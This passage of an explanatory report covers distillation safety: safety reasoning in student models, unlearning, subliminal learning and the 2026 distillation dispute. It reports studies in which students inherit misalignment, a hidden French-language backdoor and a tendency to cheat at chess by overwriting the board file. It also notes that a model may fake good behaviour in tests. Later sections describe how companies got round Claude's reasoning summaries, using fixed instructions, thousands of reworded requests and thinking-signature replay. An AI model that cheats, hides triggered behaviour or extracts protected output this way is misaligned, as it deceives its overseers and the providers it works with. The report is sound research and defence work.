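| Teacher | Qwen student, 0.5B | Llama student, 1B | Qwen student, 14B |
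|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.8 | 21.5 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 14.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek, 8B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek, 32B | 15.3 | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek, 70B | 15.8 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
| QwQ, 32B | 37.3 | 22.5 | 47.9 |

Safety reasoning helped most students. The paper reports how often five of the six students gave harmful answers before training, and the average rate fell in 28 of their 35 pairings with a teacher. The same judge model filtered the training data and graded the results, which is a reason for caution.

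A teacher's size did not reliably predict how safe its students became. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but the Llama student became much safer with the 8B teacher and gave harmful answers twice as often as before with the 70B one. QwQ made four of the five students with known starting rates less safe, although it is the same size as DeepSeek's 32B model.

The smallest teacher still isn't a good choice. The 14B Qwen student solved only 44% of a set of school mathematics problems after learning from the 1.5B teacher, compared with 77% after learning from the 8B teacher and 84% from the 70B teacher. A developer has to try several teachers and measure both safety and ability.

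Even students that had learned to reason about safety kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many students that had failed the first time gave mostly safe answers. The trained student's activations were closer to the untrained student's when its answer was unsafe. Choosing the answer whose activations least resembled the untrained student's cut harmful answers by 28% to 35% on average, but the student had to write eight answers to every prompt.

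The China Unicom team also fine-tuned DeepSeek's models on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and general reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18.4 percentage points without a noticeable loss of reasoning ability. But harmful answers fell by only 1.5 points, so most of the new refusals replaced answers that were not rated harmful in the test.

### Using distillation to remove an ability

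A model that refuses to explain something still contains the knowledge, which becomes available again if the refusal disappears. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to remove the knowledge itself, with harmless subjects standing in for dangerous ones. They tried to remove Korean from a small model that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from another that had learned arithmetic.

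Existing "unlearning" methods suppressed abilities without fully removing them. One method cut the arithmetic model's accuracy in multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and in addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%, but a little more training on the forgotten material quickly restored the ability. The researchers then trained a model with random weights to match the probabilities of the model that had undergone unlearning. This student relearned the material much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

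A further experiment helps explain the difference. The researchers trained the original bilingual model to match a model that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than a fresh student trained on the same outputs. Its weights evidently retained something about Korean that didn't show in its outputs and that the fresh student never had.

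Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the cleaned model only partly before distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random value

Here α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the random part. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a random value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.212. A larger α made the forgetting more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the data.

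The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Relearning became slower, but the model lost about 5 points on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers had to keep α at 0.25 because at 0.6 the general-knowledge score fell from 55% to 25%, no better than guessing. They repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train it, and expect that a company with more computing power could do better.

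This approach won't help much with most task-specific students, because they start from base models that already have the unwanted knowledge. A student trained from scratch learns mainly what the teacher's outputs show, so it can avoid learning an ability the teacher hides, but it will also miss refusals that never appear in the examples. The next section describes exceptions, in which traits pass to the student through apparently unrelated data.

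### Testing before and after

Developers can check for this by running the same safety tests on the teacher and on the student before and after training. Comparing the student's two results shows whether training made it less safe, and the teacher's results show whether the unsafe behaviour could have come from the examples. Without the test before training, a developer might have accepted Qwen's 8.3% unsafe rate as reasonable for a small model, not knowing that the rate had been 5.7% before training.

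The tests should cover every language and prompt format in which people will use the student. Swahili and Javanese were missing from the o1-mini training data. Of the two 8-billion-parameter students, Qwen gave more unsafe answers in these languages after training, and Llama gave slightly fewer.

A small test can easily miss a moderate change. If the unsafe rate in one language rises from 5% to 8%, a developer would need roughly 1,000 prompts per model in that language for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming each model gets different prompts. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces the number. The o1-mini study had 315 prompts per language, which is enough to detect the change in Gemma but not a change of three points.

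The tester should label each answer as harmful, a refusal, useful or unintelligible, because an unintelligible answer isn't evidence of good judgement. To count needless refusals, the test also needs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the parent's question about cleaning products.

Suppose 10 of the shop's 100,000 monthly messages are harmful. Extra training that cuts the share of these the student answers harmfully from 20% to 5% would prevent an average of 1.5 harmful answers a month. If the same training makes the student refuse another 2% of harmless messages, about 2,000 more of them will go unanswered each month. One harmful answer could matter more than all of those refusals, but the shop can't compare the two effects unless it has measured both. It may decide to keep the more helpful student and add a separate safety classifier as a second defence.

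## Traits that pass through unrelated data: subliminal learning

A student is unlikely to learn refusals that never appear in its teacher's examples, but it can sometimes pick up an unwanted trait even after a filter has removed every sign of that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026. They use the term "subliminal learning" for when a student acquires a trait from data unrelated to that trait.

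### The owl experiment

The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers instructed a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them.
3. A program discarded any answer that wasn't a list of numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This was the student.
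5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Both kinds of student trained on lists of numbers, so the format of the data can't explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

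In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, here meaning that it gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. The same happened when a misaligned teacher wrote out its working on maths problems and the researchers kept only working that was correct and harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers didn't become misaligned.

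Two later studies by overlapping teams measured this on open models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found that a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, instructed a teacher to be evil, trained students on different amounts of its numbers and asked each student 300 questions.

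| Student's training data | Unsafe answers, according to model judges | Unsafe answers, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists from an ordinary teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 lists from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 lists | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 lists | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked for a way to make money quickly, the first student suggested selling unused items and the last suggested online scams. But the evil teacher's students were about as likely as before to begin their answers to openly harmful requests with a phrase such as "Sorry". A developer who ran only the refusal tests in the previous section might have missed the change.

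Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the trait in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, with and without labelled samples, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. Ordinary prose may be easier to check. In a variant of the experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions and a filter removes any mention of what the teacher favours. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that judge models and people can often still identify the preference from subtle traces in the text.

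### Why copying numbers can change an answer about owls

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount D. For a shift this small, a model's outputs change roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. The Jacobian matrix, J, gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs on any prompt differ from the student's by about J D.

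The student trains to reduce half the square of that difference. One step of training with a small learning rate ε changes its weights by:

step = ε Jᵀ J D

To find out whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by D:

D · step = ε Dᵀ Jᵀ J D = ε ‖J D‖²

The result is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The calculation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about.

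A model with two weights and one output gives a simple example. If the teacher's shift D is (3, −1) and J is (1, 1), the teacher's and student's outputs differ by 3 − 1 = 2. With ε at 0.1, the student's step is (0.2, 0.2). The student's second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the step's dot product with D is still positive, at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the squared distance to the teacher falls from 10 to 9.28.

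The answers about owls change because the model uses many of the same weights for numbers and for owls. If the teacher learned its preference in one small training step, D points in the direction that reduces the loss on owl questions fastest. Any small enough step whose dot product with D is positive also reduces that loss a little.

The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. If the shifted weights don't affect how the model continues a list of numbers, J D is zero and the student learns nothing. The proof also requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. If the student starts elsewhere, the difference between their outputs also reflects every other difference between the two models, and the product with D can be positive or negative.

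A result about one training step also doesn't establish what happens over thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof holds only near the starting weights. A larger shift from those weights at first makes the teacher easier to distinguish from the starting model, which strengthens the signal, but it can also reduce the share of the shift that long training recovers.

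Experiments give some evidence that the small pushes add up. One uses a handwritten-digit classifier with extra, untrained outputs, a set-up that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes in detail. A student with the teacher's starting weights trains only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits. Unlike Hinton's student, which learned about 3s without seeing one, this student doesn't train on the teacher's probabilities for any digit. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with learning the digits throughout training, and that this alignment helped to cause the learning.

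Liu, Dong and colleagues looked for the same thing in language models. They measured how much more probable the biased instruction made each list of numbers. This measure barely predicted the effect of a single training step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by the same measure and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over groups raises correlations anyway, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but a weak signal in each example would produce this pattern.

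It would also explain why nobody can see the trait in the data. Suppose each list pushes the student 1 unit towards the trait on average, with random variation of 20 units. After 100 lists, the total push is 100 units, but the typical random variation is 200 (20 × √100), which hides the trait. After 10,000 lists, the total push is 10,000 units, five times the typical variation of 2,000.

### From owls to cheating at chess

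A favourite animal is a very simple trait, and a model can adopt one from a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated behaviour can pass to a student in the same way. In each experiment in the table below, the teacher and student came from the same Qwen model.

| Teacher's behaviour | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
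| Cheats at chess | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| Counts letters in a phrase | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a man's name or no name |
| Predicts the outputs of a random neural network | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |

In the chess test, a model plays against a program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. Three students, each trained on 100,000 lists of numbers from a teacher that cheated, tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games. Students of teachers that hadn't been made to cheat tried in at most 7.3% of theirs, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself. Each student played only 64 games, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

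The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The student never saw a name or a word of French in training, but it learned both the behaviour and its trigger. It also applied the rule to women's names that the teacher hadn't trained on.

The random network was the hardest task. It turns four whole numbers into four others using an arbitrary formula with 420 parameters, so the student couldn't have known the formula beforehand. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. Each score in the table is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a model predicts. The student trained on word lists and answers to general instructions, all written by the teacher, after a filter had removed all digits.

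This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. When it trained on the text alone, it learned to reply with four whole numbers, which it had almost never done before, but its predictions scored 0.00. The French rule passed through text alone, but the student needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and by the end of training it followed the rule only 8.5% of the time. Letter counting was the only skill in the table that passed easily through text. Text carries these traits much less efficiently, probably because a single token is a noisy guide to the probabilities behind it.

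The chess students also trained on probabilities, so they didn't learn only from numbers. Probabilities can reveal a teacher's preference even when the text doesn't mention it, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows. The researchers gave a teacher a preference for bears and had it score text that mentioned no animals. Words related to bears appeared among its ten most likely tokens more than 100 times as often as in the original model. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, the student acquired much less of the preference, though still some.

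Dubiński and colleagues guarded against this in two of the experiments. For the French rule, they kept only the probabilities of tokens that occur in lists of numbers, and for the random network, they removed digits and words related to the task. In the chess experiment, the 32 most likely tokens could have included words as well as digits, so some of the tendency to cheat may have passed to the student less covertly.

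Companies that train on their own models' probabilities therefore seem more exposed to subliminal learning than customers who train on text they buy. The online shop's complaint sorter also has few ways to show a trait, because it can output only the name of a desk.

### What the student seems to learn

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the owl experiment in terms of the models' internal activations. They recorded a model's activations with an instruction such as "You love cats" and with a neutral instruction, then took the average difference. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations steers it towards the trait without any instruction.

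Students still acquired the preference from a teacher that had the vector added but no instruction. Removing the vector from an instructed teacher's activations nearly eliminated the effect. The students' own activations had shifted in almost the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

The vector affects whatever the model is doing, so it slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which then also changes its answers about animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't change the original Qwen model's favourite animal, and, as this explanation predicts, students didn't acquire those preferences either.

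A single vector doesn't seem to account for the skills in *Beyond Owls*. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting raised accuracy to 48.8%, while the student reached 59.8%. On phrases that contained the letter more times than any the teacher was trained on, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student. Blank and colleagues mainly studied preferences set by an instruction, and they don't claim their explanation covers every case.

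Tang and colleagues examined which features of the numbers transmit a teacher's preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then replaced all the numbers in another model's lists with random draws from those counts. The new lists reflected how often the teacher used each number first, but not how it ordered its lists. In three small Pythia models, they still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models, they passed on only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers removed most of the effect.

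A developer could therefore compare a teacher's numbers with those of the original model and sometimes notice a difference. But almost any instruction would change the frequencies a little, and they wouldn't show which trait was responsible.

### Why some experiments find nothing

Researchers have disagreed about how easily subliminal learning occurs. Blank and colleagues found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, but not when they trained all the weights. They also found no effect with plain gradient descent, as opposed to the usual adaptive methods, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Another team had called the whole effect a by-product of LoRA.

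Feng and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the amount of data and the learning rate. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Plain gradient descent also worked when there was enough data, and Tang and colleagues found the same in a different model.

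Penalties on large changes to the weights also made the effect stronger, although the researchers had expected such restrictions to protect the student by keeping it closer to the original model. They suggest that a student with few restrictions can memorise a small set of lists one by one, while a more restricted student has to find a simple change that fits them all. A preference for cats may be such a change.

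For each set-up, Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. But a small business would probably choose LoRA because it is cheap, and at the lowest ranks the trait transferred with 10,000 examples, the number the Distil Labs platform generates.

Adding new lists strengthens the effect more than repeating the same ones. Feng and colleagues repeated the same 10,000 lists 40 times, and students with higher-rank add-ons still acquired less of the preference than they did from two passes through 25,800 distinct lists. Dong and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and also got stronger effects when they used more distinct lists.

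In these experiments, more data also made the trait more specific. With 1,000 lists, a teacher that favoured tigers tended to produce a student that favoured lions. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose more than its preference for any other in only 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 lists, but in 14 of 16 with 40,000. A developer who tests a small pilot batch might find no trait, or the wrong one, and then scale up.

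Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of 30 possible answers in each student, relative to each answer's starting probability. In 75.3% of cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. For instance, training on data from a teacher that favoured emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Testing a student only for the trait suspected in the teacher can therefore miss the transfer.

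Whether the trait shows up also depends on how the test is worded. Many of Feng's students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen student. Later results also suggested that the effect requires shared weights. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass letter counting from a Qwen model to NVIDIA's Nemotron, which reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control. Blank and colleagues tested Qwen and OLMo less directly, without training a student. They checked whether one model's steering vector made the other model's numbers easier to predict, and found that OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

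Tang and colleagues have since shown that the condition isn't absolute. They trained small students on numbers generated by teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group. In the table, "initial weights" means a model's random values before any training. The first four rows are for Pythia models.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in points |
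|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than expected by chance. But the effect was usually much smaller when the models differed, and the strongest Pythia cases often came after training so long that the student got worse at language generally.

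With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of this transfer depended on explicit animal names. When the researchers left those names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

In a test with larger models, Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of that name from the data it generated. After training on 100,000 examples, a student based on Google's Gemma ranked GPT first among its possible identities. They conclude that basing the student on a different model from the teacher weakens the effect but isn't a reliable safeguard.

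A large teacher and a much smaller student can't have identical starting weights, because they have different numbers of weights. The small students in most of this report's cases therefore seem less likely to pick up a teacher's traits this way than the copies in the owl experiment. Tang's smallest Pythia model acquired little from any of the larger ones, although it passed its own preference to every larger model with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These results cover one preference in one family of small models, so they're only weak evidence about what a 3-billion-parameter student would acquire from a 70-billion-parameter teacher.

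Merging specialists trained from one base model, as Upstage did for Solar Open 2, meets the theorem's starting condition exactly. Upstage's student also trains on the specialists' full probabilities, which carry traits better than text does. If a coding specialist learned to cheat on tests, it might pass that tendency to the student even through problems that offer no chance to cheat. This is an inference, since none of these experiments merged specialists. Long training may move specialists too far from the base model for the theorem to apply.

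A pruned student keeps many of the original model's weights, and the developer can use the original as a teacher to repair it. None of the studies described here tested such a student. In Tang's experiments, models with the same initial weights as the teacher but different training acquired more of the teacher's traits than unrelated models did, and less than identical ones, so a pruned student might be partly exposed.

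### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Some defences work only if the developer knows which trait to measure. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured how far a student had moved towards a particular trait during training and penalised it for going beyond a set limit. This cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Kitkana and Arora tested another training method meant to prevent subliminal learning, but their digit classifier still acquired the teacher's ability.

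Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe a method called STIFLE that looks for an unknown trait. The teacher writes data for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. Every copy's weights change in a different way because every task needs different skills. But if the teacher leaves the same trait in everything it writes, part of the change should be nearly the same in all of them. STIFLE estimates the direction of that part as:

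trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ m

Here m is the average change in the weights, and S is a matrix that measures how much the changes vary between tasks. In the simplest case, the formula divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose that over four tasks the change is 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and 10, 10, 2 and 2 along a skill's direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change is mostly along the skill's direction. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the result is almost entirely along the trait's direction.

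Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences with ten tasks, including summarising news and continuing lists of colours. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. When they removed the right amount, the preference disappeared and the student did its task about as well as before. When they moved the weights far in the same direction, the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could use this method to discover an unknown trait.

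All the evidence comes from animal preferences in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA. The researchers used the same instruction for every task, which makes the trait unusually consistent. They didn't test a trait with a trigger, such as the French rule. The method always produces some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to work out whether that direction means anything.

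### Checks that don't depend on reading the data

The filters described earlier remove bad examples but can't be expected to catch a signal spread thinly over thousands of acceptable ones. Testing the teacher before it generates any data is more promising, because a teacher without a harmful trait has none to pass on. But a test can easily miss a trait that appears only with a trigger. For example, testers would have missed the French rule if none of their prompts contained a woman's name. Cloud and colleagues also warn that a model that fakes good behaviour may not show the problem in tests.

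Developers should therefore also test the student after it has trained on the full dataset, and compare it with a control student trained on data from an ordinary version of the teacher. The test should cover related traits, everyday questions and, if the student is an agent, tasks in which it could cheat.

A record of each model's lineage would show which students to examine most closely. It should list the exact weights the model started from, the models that wrote or scored its training data, the instructions those models had, and whether the student trained on text or probabilities. Product names aren't enough, because models with different names can share an origin. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. If a developer later discovers that one model cheats, the developer could also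 use the record to find every model that learned from that model.

Choosing a student from a different base model is an easy precaution when the developer needs only the teacher's text. It is less practical for on-policy distillation, which works best when the two models share a vocabulary. The precaution can also fail, as it did with Dong's Gemma student. Where the stakes are high, developers with access to the student's activations and weights can also examine them with methods like those of Blank and Egan.

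The online shop could do some of this, but it usually can't find out how a commercial teacher was made. It can start its student from another company's open model, though that company may already have trained the model on the same teacher's outputs.

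## Training on another company's model: the 2026 distillation dispute

When the online shop buys answers from a commercial model, it accepts terms that usually forbid using those answers to build a competing model. In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese ones of breaking such terms on a large scale, using thousands of fake accounts.

The accusations began in February. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000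 to DeepSeek.

The White House took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

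### What the agencies and Anthropic reported in September

On September 8, the US security and law enforcement agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

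The advisory is hard to check because it lists the American models each company used but doesn't give the evidence. Some of its dates also don't fit. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025. Two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used some of the newer models for later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory doesn't separate the versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs.

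The same month, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much more detail about seven Chinese companies. It published counts for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days it covers, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
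| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's campaign had a twelfth as many exchanges as Alibaba's in total, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some for training. Even so, DeepSeek had earlier needed only about 800,000 examples to train its six small reasoning models.

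The report includes the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, because of how they got their data. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with those models.

DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. The company said its base model had learned from web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers by OpenAI models, but that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. That reply covers only the original R1, so it does not address the traffic of July 2026. Chinese state media have focused on possible penalties, as in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

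### Measures since September

The US government has mostly proposed measures against distillation rather than adopted them. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not added any company to the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to foreign organisations, and Z.AI was already on it for other reasons. A week later, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would have the government's standards institute advise companies on defences. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

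On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and recommended penalizing those who take them. They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data.

The companies' own defences may have had more effect so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26 that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. The source expected further delay from a November 19 US rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. This is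 one person's account, but there is little other evidence about how a student model fares when its teacher's answers become harder to get.

### What a buyer of text can copy

A company that can buy only a teacher model's text output can still train its own model to copy anything the answers show, such as how the teacher writes code, uses tools or lays out a solution. It can also use the teacher as a grader. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria to get scores for reinforcement learning, and Z.AI and Xiaomi had Claude rate training data. Text-only access is therefore enough for both training methods in the first section, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

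Paid access to another company's model doesn't provide the teacher's weights or full probabilities, so the buyer can't use on-policy distillation in the form Qwen's developers did. It also doesn't normally include the model's private reasoning, which is the most valuable text for training a student to solve long problems. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, and many of the distillation campaigns tried to get the full reasoning.

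Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning inside marked sections before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Another company tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests, found that a few worked, and built a larger campaign on those. Moonshot and DeepSeek used the "thinking signature", a code Claude returns with its answer that lets Anthropic's software look up the reasoning later in the conversation. They saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

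The companies also needed realistic and varied questions. Xiaomi took conversations users had with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to collect more conversations. The replayed conversations included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users.

### How providers find it

A distillation campaign can't be identified from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

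Providers can't reliably detect distillation from the number of requests each account sends. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. At Alibaba's peak, 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 each. That rate is easier to notice, but a busy company could also reach it. Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, related internet addresses and identical timing. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

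The agencies also recommend comparing what each subscriber pays with how much they use, and watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. They want providers to share what they find, because a campaign can span several companies and cloud services.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", but neither of its reports gives an error rate. The rate matters because nearly all customers are legitimate. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 4,975 legitimate ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts are legitimate. If linking accounts to one another cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, only about 500 legitimate accounts are flagged, and 90% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent.

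The shop could easily be one of the false alarms, because it sends 10,000 nearly identical prompts about a narrow subject in a few hours to train a model. An identity check would delay the shop a little. A ban could stop its complaint handling if the shop still relied on the large model for hard cases. The agencies' second recommendation, to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, could be worse, because the shop would unknowingly train its student on degraded data.

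Some defences also affect customers who aren't suspected of distillation. Since Fable 5.1, new accounts that use Claude through Anthropic's API can't edit the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This blocks a common way of extracting the reasoning, but developers who shorten old messages to save money may have to change their software. Summarising Claude's reasoning also gives honest customers less to check when Claude makes a mistake.

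### Marks that survive training

Account data can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not that it trained on them. A watermark in the answers could help show that it did. Before the teacher generates each token, its software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same tokens.

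Suppose ordinary text is 50% green and a student's is 52%. In 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

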